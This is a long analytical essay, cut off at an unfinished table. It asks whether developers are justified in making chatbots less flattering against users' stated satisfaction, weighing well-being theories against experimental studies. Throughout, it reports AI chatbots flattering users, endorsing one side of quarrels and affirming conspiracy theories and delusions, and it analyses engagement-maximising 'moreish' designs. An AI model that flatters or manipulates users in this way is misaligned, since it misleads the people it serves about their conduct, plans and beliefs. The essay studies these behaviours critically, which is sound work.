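The simplest desire theory counts only present desires, which leads to absurd results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a boy who holds a gun to his head, wanting to punish his mother for keeping him from a nightclub. He would not be better off pulling the trigger. Adding up satisfied desires over a lifetime doesn't work either. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for more every morning. Someone who took it would satisfy thousands of extra desires, yet nobody has a reason to start.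 If a chatbot made the bus driver crave its next compliment, the developer could not count each satisfied craving as a benefit to him.

The usual response is to prioritize desires about one's life as a whole. The bus driver may care more about not spending his seventies alone than about having company on any particular evening. OpenAI's resignation-letter example relies on the same idea, because the model weighs a known long-term goal against the immediate request. But people form such goals from what they have experienced. An orphan raised in a monastery may turn down work outside as a cook or gardener only because he has no idea what either life would be like. After years alone, the bus driver may rank the chatbot first for a similar reason.

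### The desires he would have if informed

The philosopher Peter Railton dealt with ignorance by imagining a better-informed version of the same person. Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms* quotes a passage from Railton's book of that name in which an ordinary person, A, becomes A+ by gaining unlimited powers of thought and imagination and all the facts, including facts about himself. On this account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want.

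This last step matters because what A+ would want for A may differ from what he would want for himself. A+ might have no use for a chatbot's compliments, but he would know that A is lonely and that the local choir doesn't meet until September, so he might want A to enjoy the chatbot until then. Developers who base the user's interest on the tastes of a wise and well-connected person have skipped this step.

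Reflective endorsement, the standard in Claude's constitution, is similar to Railton's but less demanding, since real people sometimes manage informed, unhurried thought. It is appealing because people can be wrong about their interests by their own standards. *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of Ernesto, who will die under a boulder unless he cuts off his own hand. He really doesn't want to, but he would want himself to do it if he could think dispassionately.

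Nobody can consult A+, however, and developers who guess what he would want will tend to project their own preferences. Another problem is that a person may not have the desires he would have if he were informed. Suppose the bus driver doesn't want to join the choir but would want to if he knew what it was like. Joining would satisfy none of his actual desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats a theory that says joining would still benefit him as an objective list theory that uses hypothetical desires as evidence of what is good for him. The fact that he would want to join if he were informed gives a developer a strong reason to tell him about the choir, since he may then come to want it, but a much weaker reason to treat him as though he already does.

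The bus driver may also hear all the facts and not change his mind. John Rawls's original grass-counter was a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knew all her options and still wanted above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that if she is informed and not neurotic, counting is the best life for her. By the same reasoning, if the bus driver knows why the chatbot praises him, has tried the choir and still prefers his evenings at home, his informed desires give no reason to override him.

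### The desires he wants to have

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper on free will provides a standard that doesn't depend on an imaginary adviser. A person can have desires about his own desires, and Frankfurt called it a second-order volition when a person wants a particular desire to move him to act. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare explains this with two addicts who both want the drug and also want not to take it. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to abstain, while the wanton addict doesn't care which desire he acts on. In a passage quoted in notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt writes that a person feels the lack of free will in "the discrepancy between his will and his second-order volitions".

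Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to want it in order to explain freedom and personhood, but developers can also apply the distinction to well-being. If the bus driver reaches for his phone every evening and wishes he didn't, a less flattering model may help him become the person he wants to be. If he is content to want his hour of praise, this standard gives the developer no grounds to override him. If he has never thought about it, he resembles Frankfurt's wanton and has no wish about his own desire yet for the developer to respect or frustrate.

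A developer can ask a user what is in his interest, which is a considerable advantage, but his answer might come from embarrassment. For example, he may wish he didn't enjoy the chatbot only because his daughter laughed at him for it.

### A list of goods

Objective list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people apart from any pleasure they bring or desires they satisfy. The bus driver's evenings do badly by this standard. He learns nothing true about his stories, and the hour is not friendship if friendship requires somebody who cares about him. OpenAI comes close to using such a list when it has its models assume that people want to learn, improve and find the truth, although it presents this as a guess about their goals.

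The common objection is that such lists are élitist, because they count things as good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. Some philosophers answer with a hybrid theory, on which friendship benefits the bus driver only if he also enjoys it or wants it. On that view, making the chatbot less appealing would improve his life only if he ended up with a friend and enjoyed or wanted the friendship. A list may also include autonomy, meaning living one's own life in an informed and reflective way, which would count against the developer managing him without his knowledge.

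No theory of well-being settles whether a developer may act on it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone could hold a very elitist view of the good life and still oppose all paternalism, and on some readings Mill came close to this position. A developer that proves the bus driver would be better off with human friends has met only one of the conditions for overriding him.

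### Better off, as judged by themselves

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend nudging people towards better choices, an approach they call libertarian paternalism. Their test for a good nudge is whether it will "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". An AI that is frank by default but lets users easily change this could pass the test, and its developer would apparently not have to choose a theory of the good life.

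But the test doesn't specify when people judge or what state they are in. The café owner judges one way while reading the compliments and another way after paying her first month's wages. Thaler and Sunstein suggested an answer when they described bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. A judge who met those conditions would be rather like A+.

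Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that people have no inner rational agent. They use "preference purification" for the practice of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and working out what the person would have chosen without them. They say this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists expect to find consistent preferences once they correct for the mistakes, but the three argue that this expectation has no basis in psychology.

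One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Researchers asked some students to choose between a mug and various sums of money, and these students valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students received the mug first and named a price for selling it back, with a median of $7.12. It seems irrational for the wording to more than double the value, but that doesn't show which figure is mistaken.

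In one thought experiment, Joe takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly what each food would do for his health and how much he would enjoy it, but nothing in logic or economics fixes how he should weigh health against enjoyment. If his reasoning leaves the matter undecided, he breaks no rule by taking whatever is in front, as Joe does. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference to recover.

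Infante and colleagues also do not accept that the rational agent is System 2, psychologists' label for slow, reflective thinking, as opposed to the fast, automatic thinking of System 1. Reflective thinking evolved later and mainly supports automatic thinking, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

This is a serious problem for a developer who believes that the bus driver would choose franker company on reflection. He might reflect on a Sunday, after a good talk with his daughter, and choose frankness, then reflect on a wet Tuesday and choose praise, without making a mistake either time. The café owner's case is different because leaving wages out of a budget is plainly a mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes, as when confusing tariffs lead people to pay more for the same energy.

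A later paper, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how the person reasons. This may answer the psychological complaint, but it helps a developer less, because the bus driver could make his attitudes fit together whichever kind of evening he chose.

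### Sunstein's reply

Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, responds to a separate paper that Sugden wrote alone, which made a similar case. Sunstein replies that most nudges need no theory of hidden preferences, because people already know what they want. For example, Luke, who has heart disease, means to take his medicine but forgets, and he is glad when his doctor texts him. Sunstein compares such nudges to a satellite navigation device, which is paternalistic about the route but not the destination.

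Other people know that they lack self-control. Ted, for example, wishes he could stop smoking, and manages it when frightening pictures appear on the packets. Sugden doubted that many people admit to such problems, so Sunstein asked about 200 people online, and 70% said they had a self-control issue.

In the remaining cases, the nudge produces the preference. Mary gets a cheap, limited health plan by default, likes it, and has no interest in switching. If she had started in the expensive, comprehensive plan, she would have liked that one equally well. Sunstein concedes that his test doesn't show which plan is better for her. It only rules out plans she would dislike afterwards. To choose among the others, somebody has to examine her welfare directly or find out what informed people choose when they decide actively. He also admits some discomfort about counting approval that the planner has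 created, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother.

Sugden (2017), in a reply also called *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, objects that even later approval may be unstable. In another of Sunstein's examples, Thomas agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing. Sugden adds that Thomas might see a website that stresses the risks just before the operation, and wish he had said no. He also thinks the survey question set the bar very low and nudged people towards agreeing, since it began "Many people believe". He would rather look at how many people use tools to restrain themselves. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users had a "panic button" that locked them out for a while. It locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or one in 900.

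Sunstein's reply works for the café owner, who has a goal but is mistaken about how to reach it, and for a bus driver who wishes he spent less time with the chatbot. But a bus driver who is content with the chatbot is in Mary's position. He likes being flattered because he is used to it, and he might have liked a franker companion just as much if he had started with one. A developer who changes the chatbot may be doing him good, but can't claim to be deferring to his judgment.

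### How use can rise while welfare falls

Developers rarely ask people like Ted what they want. They look at what users do, which is a poor guide to what people with a self-control problem want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of how a company can misjudge what its users want in this way, even if it cares only about them. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest finish the potato chips and refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

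The model was built for social media feeds, but a chatbot's message can stand in for a post. It divides the user into an impulsive System 1 and a forward-looking System 2, and treats System 2's preferences as the user's own.

1. A message is worth *v* on average to System 2 while it is still interested. Reading it costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
2. After each message, System 2 wants to continue with probability *q*, so on average it wants 1/(1 − *q*) messages. A high *q* means that the conversation has a long span.
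3. After each message, System 1 carries on automatically with probability *p*. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.
4. Once System 2 has had enough, the user still can't leave until System 1 lets go. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) messages on average, each of which costs *W* and is worth nothing.
5. System 2 foresees all this, and doesn't open the app if the whole visit would be a net loss.

Adding up these steps gives the expected number of messages and the expected net benefit:

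Messages = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Moreishness therefore raises use and lowers benefit, and the company observes only use. The table shows this with invented numbers, where *W* is 1.

| Version of the chatbot | *v* | *q* | *p* | Messages | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
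| Harder to stop | 3 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| Padded | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

All three redesigns double the number of messages. One doubles the benefit to the user and the other two halve it, but an A/B test that counted messages would give the same result for all three. The main theorem in Kleinberg and colleagues is that the most-used version can fail to be the best for users only in these two ways. It must be more moreish, or else have a longer span and a lower value per message. A chatbot that ends every answer by offering to do one more thing may well be more moreish. One that spreads a page of advice over ten messages has a longer span and a lower value per message.

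The model also explains why heavy users sometimes quit abruptly. If the company keeps raising *p* in the original version, its figures keep improving as use climbs from 5 messages to 15, but the benefit falls from 10 to zero at *p* = 10/11. Beyond that point, System 2 stops opening the app and use drops to zero.

However, moreishness is not always bad. Suppose warmth makes a conversation harder to leave but also more valuable, so that *v* is 3 + *p*. As *p* increases, the benefit rises from 10 to a peak of about 11.5 at *p* = 0.55, then falls to zero near *p* = 0.94. So a developer who finds that warmth increases use still doesn't know whether to reduce the warmth.

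The model assumes that the reflective half of a person has settled preferences with authority over the rest, which Infante and colleagues deny. It also assumes that users correctly foresee how a visit will turn out on average, so they never visit expecting to end up worse off. This fits the bus driver, who knows what his evenings are like, better than the café owner, who could keep coming back even though the visits leave her worse off, because flattery misleads her about the value of the advice.

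### Two answers and four ratings

Suppose a developer has two answers to the café owner's question and gives each to half of a large group of people with similar plans. Each person rates how glad they are that they got the answer, from 1 to 5, on the same day and again a month later. These ratings are invented.

| Answer | Today | After a month |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Frank | 4.0 | 4.2 |

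Users rate the flattering answer 0.6 points higher than the frank one today, but 1.1 points lower after a month. If both ratings count equally, the frank answer averages 4.1 and the flattering one 3.85. The flattering answer comes out ahead only if today's rating gets more than about 65% of the weight. The next table applies each standard to these figures and to a different case, in which users never regret the flattery and still rate it 4.6 after a month.

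| Standard | With regret | Without regret |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure over time | Probably frank | Flattering, unless it leads to losses that hurt later |
| Present desires | Flattering, if she wants encouragement | The same |
| Desires about her life as a whole | Frank, since she wants to keep her savings | Frank, if the plan still endangers them |
| Informed desires | Frank, if the month taught her about the budget | Depends on why she has no regret |
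| Desires she wants to have | The ratings don't show this | The same |
| Objective list | Frank, for the knowledge | Frank |
| As judged by themselves | Flattering today, frank later | Either, since both groups approve |

Hedonists would need to know what happened between the two dates. If the pleasure of the flattering answer lasted for three weeks and faded only in the fourth, it would average 4.2 over the month, compared with about 4.05 for the frank answer. They would then favor the frank answer only if its later benefits made up the difference.

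The ratings after a month are not necessarily informed either. If roadworks kept customers away from a well-planned café, the owner might unfairly blame the flattering answer. The drop to 3.1 would be better evidence if the raters had done nothing in the meantime except check their sums.

If the user never regrets the flattery, the developer has to find out why. She may have learned about the wages, coped, and still be glad of the flattery. She may not have looked at her accounts yet. Or a month of praise may have changed what she expects, so that frankness now seems rude. She would give the same 4.6 in all three cases, but informed desire clearly supports the flattering answer only in the first. Orwell's worry applies to the third, though a developer should apply it to both answers, because people who got the frank answer may have rated it 4.2 only after growing used to frankness.

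A developer that still prefers the frank answer can't use her approval to justify it. It has to argue either that flattery undermines something else she wants, such as keeping her savings, or that knowing the truth is good for her whether or not she cares about it. The bus driver has no savings at stake and no wish to change, so in that case the developer may have only the argument about truth and friendship, and it should say so openly.

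### Making claims about reflection testable

A developer can easily defend an appeal to reflective endorsement against any evidence. If users complain about a franker model, the developer can say they have not reflected yet; if they stop complaining, that they have come to accept it; and if they are still complaining after six months, that they need more time or better information. A company could have given any of these answers to the people who wanted GPT-4o back without learning anything about them.

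To make a real prediction about what users endorse, the developer has to say beforehand what would count against it. The developer should specify the users, the behaviour, the question, the date and the facts people will have when they judge. In the café case, it might predict that most users will choose frankness for their next plan after they read both answers, learn that the flattering one ignored the wages, and take a week to think. If most of them choose flattery, the developer was wrong about what they endorse.

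These users have read both answers, which reduces the risk that they, like Mary, approve of whatever they happened to get. Mill similarly thought that only people who had experienced two kinds of pleasure were competent to rank them. To check for the problem Sugden raises, the developer could also ask some users whether they would give up encouragement for accuracy, and others whether they would give up accuracy for encouragement. If the answers depend on the wording, the users have no settled judgment to appeal to.

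Kleinberg and colleagues suggest detecting overuse by comparing how long people want to spend on a product with how long they actually spend. A company can also check whether users often leave just after a break reminder, or whether more of them turn reminders on as use grows. Longer sessions among a shrinking number of users would be another bad sign. But minimising regretted use would be a mistake, because regretted use also falls when people abandon the product.

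Later ratings are also distorted because users who have left don't submit them. The frank answer's 4.2 would mean little if the users who hated it had cancelled their subscriptions before the month ended.

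## Testing whether satisfaction and interest come apart

A developer that replaces a flattering model with a franker one, and says it did so for its users, is making three claims that evidence could support or refute:

1. Users prefer the flattering behaviour. Otherwise there is no satisfaction to override.
2. The behaviour harms them by a standard they accept, such as a goal they have stated or their own later judgment.
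3. The replacement does better. This doesn't follow from the harm, because a franker model may fail people in some other way.

In the café case, a survey showing that people like praise for their business plans would support only the first claim. To support the third, researchers would have to give similar plans to both models and see which owners ended up better off.

The results also depend on what researchers compare flattering chatbots with, which has included disapproving chatbots, neutral ones, ordinary defaults and no chatbot at all. A developer mostly needs to know how its current default chatbot compares with a franker one, and few studies test that.

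### How much flattery people like

The best-known evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in Science in March 2026. In one experiment, 800 American adults recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those with the endorsing chatbot rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to return with similar questions. Two more experiments, in which 1,605 people read a reply about an imagined quarrel, produced similar results.

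People might prefer an agreeable AI only because they dislike disapproval, so a neutral option is a useful comparison. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 Americans each talked briefly about a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o, one that agreed, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeable version, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

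*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) included an ordinary default, unlike the other two experiments. In it, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with GPT-5.4-mini, which either behaved as it normally does or was instructed to put accuracy first, to be supportive, or to agree even against the facts. The accuracy-first version scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the default. Participants also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less trustworthy. Neither the supportive nor the agreeing version, both designed to be sycophantic, scored significantly higher than the default. But the default was already fairly sycophantic. On one benchmark, it agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time, while an even-handed model would do so about half the time.

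*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which users liked a chatbot with added sycophancy slightly less than the default. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, but they count against the idea that people always want more flattery.

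People's liking for flattery therefore seems to level off at about the amount in current defaults. If so, a developer that makes its default less flattering will override its users' satisfaction, while one that declines to add more flattery may not. OpenAI's experience in April 2025 doesn't quite fit this pattern, since users in its A/B test preferred the more flattering GPT-4o and came back to it more often. But that update also changed other things, and coming back daily is a different measure from a rating.

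The preference also changes with time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to relationship-seeking, which joked, claimed feelings and showed interest in the user. Relationship-seeking differs from sycophancy, though a companion chatbot may well have both. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. A moderately warm version was the most popular throughout, and people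 never found warm versions more helpful. A developer that relies on ratings of single conversations will overestimate how much its users want this warmth.

People may also not realise what they are choosing. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often described the endorsing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites a finding by Noshin and colleagues that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy as it happens. If users prefer a chatbot because they mistake its agreement for an impartial opinion, their preference carries less weight than an informed one, and a developer could begin by correcting the mistake.

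### Quarrels and apologies

The main harm that Cheng and colleagues report is to how people see their own conduct. After discussing a real quarrel with a chatbot, participants whose chatbot endorsed them felt more in the right than those whose chatbot disapproved, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, by 0.49 points. The effects were two to three times as large in one of the experiments with imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those whose chatbot had endorsed them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those whose chatbot had disapproved.

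One of the experiments with imagined quarrels also varied the chatbot's tone. A warm, human-like style did not change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The effect came from the chatbot's endorsement, so a developer worried about it could make the chatbot agree less without making it less friendly.

It is less clear that the participants were worse off by their own standards. In the imagined quarrels, Reddit users had already judged the person to be in the wrong, which gave some outside reason to think an apology was due. Nobody had judged the real quarrels, and Cheng and colleagues explain in an earlier version of the paper that they sought out ambiguous ones, where people's views might shift. Somebody who decides not to apologise for something they didn't do has lost nothing. The experiment also didn't follow participants beyond their stated intentions, so we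 don't know who apologised, whether it helped, or who was later glad of their decision.

A better argument for harm is that many people ask for advice to learn how a quarrel looks to an outsider, and the endorsing chatbot was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. These people were pleased with the advice even though it didn't give them the outside view they wanted.

A disapproving chatbot is also an awkward baseline, because one that faults everybody will produce more apologies, including unnecessary ones, which may explain part of the gap between the two groups. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because readers tended to take neutral replies as mild approval. Ibrahim and colleagues built one by having a second model remove the validating language from GPT-4o's replies. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, they found that discussing a conflict once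 with the sycophantic version, rather than the neutral one, did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blame is a different outcome from willingness to apologise, so both results can be true. Together they suggest that the effect of removing flattery depends a good deal on how critical the replacement is.

### Three weeks of agreeable advice

Ibrahim and colleagues studied repeated conversations because most people who confide in a chatbot do so more than once. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it over three weeks. They chose personal topics involving something they had done or were considering that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

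Participants with the agreeable version rated their satisfaction with their real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral version. They also came closer to treating the chatbot as equal to their friends and family as a source of advice, with a gap 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. They spent as much time with other people as before, and their emotional well-being and intellectual humility were no different.

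Of these studies, this one comes closest to supporting all three claims. Most people offered a choice took the agreeable version, the people who used it reported lower social satisfaction, and those with a less flattering replacement reported higher social satisfaction. But the difference is small, at a fifth of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the neutral group were more satisfied than the average person in the agreeable group, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The study's preregistration also listed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, not a primary one.

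The people who talked to the agreeable version also felt better afterwards than the neutral group did, and they found the conversations more helpful. Someone who thinks well-being consists of pleasure would have to weigh a dozen pleasant conversations against a slightly less satisfying social life. It also isn't obvious that the dissatisfaction was a mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues trace part of it to participants feeling almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them, and some people's friends are poor listeners.

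The paper's title suggests that human contact came to feel more effortful over time, but the evidence about effort comes from a separate experiment with a single conversation. In it, 592 people discussed a problem with the agreeable or the neutral version, then predicted how discussing it with someone close to them would go. Those who had used the agreeable version expected to need more effort to be understood, by 0.18 standard deviations, and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through. The researchers did not track any later conversations with those close to them. The expectation might fade by the next morning, or it might discourage people from calling a friend.

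### What ratings did once people had acted

Experiments with volunteers seldom reveal serious harm, partly because researchers take care to prevent it, but records of ordinary use can. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had a model classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they called disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. This standard suits the question of override well because it refers to each person's own values and not to a general idea of a good life.

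Severe cases were rare. In its summary of the research, Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. When less severe cases are included, the rate was highest for relationships and lifestyle, at about 9.5%, and close to zero for software development. These figures count conversations that might do harm, and in most of them the researchers could not see whether harm followed.

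Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a thumbs-up more often than average. The thumbs-up rate was well below average when the text suggested that a user had already acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgments. Some users had sent Claude's draft to a partner or relative, then returned to say "it wasn't me", or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

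A developer would expect this reversal if satisfaction and interest diverge, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers compared different conversations rather than following the same people from a happy rating to an unhappy one. Signs of regret also helped them identify the conversations where people had acted, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. A man who sent Claude's draft, made up with his girlfriend and never mentioned it again would not appear in the group. The result shows that some people regret such advice and that an earlier thumbs-up does not rule this out, but it doesn't show how common regret is.

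False beliefs were the exception, because users who seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it still gave more thumbs-up than average. Some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most expressed no regret. This is a serious problem for any developer that hopes to find harm by asking users again later, since the most badly misled users may be among the most satisfied. The developer also can't justify overriding these users' satisfaction by citing anything they currently say. Its justification has to be that they care about the truth and have been misinformed.

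Sycophancy explains only part of this. Validation was the most common way Claude distorted beliefs, but distorted actions mostly came from complete scripts that people had asked for. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient. A model could be entirely frank about a user's plan to confront her mother and still write the whole script for her.

### Where Claude flatters most

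Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a better idea of how often ordinary advice is sycophantic. The study started with a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader judged whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position under challenge, and gave praise in proportion to merit.

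By this measure, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations overall, so the rates already mentioned for spirituality (38%) and relationships (25%) are well above average. Relationships made up 12% of the sample, which implies about 1,100 sycophantic conversations, more than for any other subject. In a typical case, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Users also argued back more often about relationships, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15% for other subjects. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations when users argued back and 9% when they didn't.

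Developers can use these figures to decide where to look for harm, but not to determine whether there is any, because Anthropic had no information on what people did next or whether they were glad of the advice. The figure for spirituality is especially hard to interpret. Grading a response for pushback requires some idea of what Claude should have pushed back on, which is not obvious when someone asks whether a dream was a message from her late father. Relationship advice is a clearer case because it involves another person with a different account of events.

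### Evidence that flattering advice still helps

The best evidence against a general claim of harm is an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann. They took 30 decision problems that economists already use, so that they could not pick the ones most likely to show an effect. Some have correct answers, such as working out a tax bill, and others depend on personal preferences, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger. Each of 1,510 American adults did ten of them. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or discussed the problem with a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. The chatbot had either an ordinary prompt or one that told it to help people feel confident in their leaning.

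The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. If people simply absorbed this slant, those leaning towards a high number and those leaning towards a low one should have moved further apart. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% predicted that they would.

The two groups moved closer together. Without a chatbot, their average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot lowered the first group's choices by 0.11 standard deviations and raised the second group's by 0.10, which closed about a fifth of the gap. On problems with correct answers, it also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think that the chatbot, though agreeable, mentioned enough things people had overlooked to outweigh the flattery.

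With the more sycophantic prompt, the gap shrank by only 0.03 standard deviations, much less than with the ordinary version and too little to distinguish from no change. The more sycophantic version also tended to reduce errors less, though the difference was not always statistically significant, and it made people more certain of their answers.

On these problems, consulting an ordinary, somewhat flattering chatbot was better than consulting none. That is useful to know when deciding whether to consult one, but a developer choosing between versions needs to know whether less flattery would be better still. The experiment partly answers this, because the less sycophantic of the two versions did more good. But users also liked that version slightly more, so serving their interest on these tasks did not require overriding their satisfaction. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a chatbot franker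 than the ordinary one, which users would probably dislike.

Their measure is also limited because moving towards the middle is not in itself an improvement when a problem has no correct answer. Someone who leans towards giving a stranger most of the money, and gives less after a chat, has not necessarily made a better decision. People did feel surer of their choices, but the more sycophantic chatbot made them even surer, so confidence is poor evidence of better decisions, and the gain in accuracy is stronger evidence.

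The problems were also mostly impersonal, and the stakes were small. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may do more damage where people's identity or self-image is involved, as in politics and personal conflict. The café owner's case falls in between. Her budget is arithmetic, and even a flattering chatbot may mention wages, but she has dreamed of the café for years and may not want to hear it.

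### Lonely and distressed users

A developer that cuts back warmth or praise has the most reason to worry about users with few other sources of comfort. Kirk and colleagues cite work suggesting that chatbots can lift mood, reduce loneliness and even ease suicidal thoughts. They also cite work that points to dependence and less time with other people, especially among heavy users. Brandon Estrella's account of how GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt is evidence of benefit, but from a single case.

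Their own trial found neither much benefit nor much harm. After four weeks, people with relationship-seeking chatbots scored the same as people with colder ones on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being, and on another of loneliness and social connection. The warmer chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but the effect shrank over the weeks.

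People whom the researchers assigned to discuss emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a missed benefit rather than harm, though they did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

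Attachment to the chatbots grew while enjoyment of them fell. People with warmer chatbots were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and more interested in having an AI companion in future. Over the month, 23% of participants across all versions became more distressed at parting from the chatbot while liking it less. The researchers estimate that a warm chatbot produces one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who use it instead of a cold one, or one for every 11 when the conversations are also emotional. The pattern resembles dependence, but a person can have it without wanting to stop using the chatbot, and it did not come with worse health within the month.

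These averages for the general population could hide opposite effects that cancel out. The retired bus driver might gain a good deal from his evening hour while a student with plenty of friends loses a little. Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether agreeable advice affected people with weaker social networks differently, and found no sign of it in their main results. That is mildly reassuring about harm to isolated people, but we can infer little from it about people in acute distress, whom neither trial set out to recruit.

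For people in crisis, most of the evidence comes from records of cases that went wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention an analysis by Moore and colleagues of chat logs from psychologically harmed users, which found high rates of sycophantic messages. Logs selected this way can show how flattery might contribute to harm, for example by confirming a delusion, but not how often the same messages do no harm or some good. Anthropic also found people telling Claude they had turned to it because they could not reach or afford a professional, so if a franker model drives such people away, some of them will have nobody to talk to.

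### Whether a franker model does better

Only a few of these experiments compare an ordinary model with a franker one and measure results. The clearest is the second study by Naveed and Fain, in which 198 people drafted emails, for example to complain about a wrong delivery, and revised them with feedback from one of the same four versions. People with the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 9 for the default, but their final emails were no better. The difference was 0.03 points on a five-point scale, and the margin of error makes an advantage of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

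When a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer on factual questions, the accuracy-first model ended up correct 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default model. But the participants were discussing policy or writing simple emails, where this reliability had little chance to help them. A developer could fairly argue that the benefit would appear in harder tasks, but it would have to test that, because in the tasks tested so far users were less satisfied and gained nothing measurable.

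Some of that loss in satisfaction may be avoidable. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the model's tone along with its willingness to disagree, so participants may have rated it lower because of its tone. If so, a warmer way of disagreeing would narrow the gap between what users like and what serves them, and the developer would not have to override user satisfaction as much.

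Developers have shown that they can reduce sycophancy. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on invented relationship problems in which the user pushes back, and the model was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in difficult test conversations. Anthropic warns that much else changed between the two models. It also measured only what the model wrote, so the improvement is in compliance with Claude's constitution. Whether users' relationships went any better is unknown.

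### Where the gap is shown and where it is inferred

The table sets the studies of users against the three claims.

| Study and situation | Do users prefer it? | Does it harm them by their own standard? | Does the replacement do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
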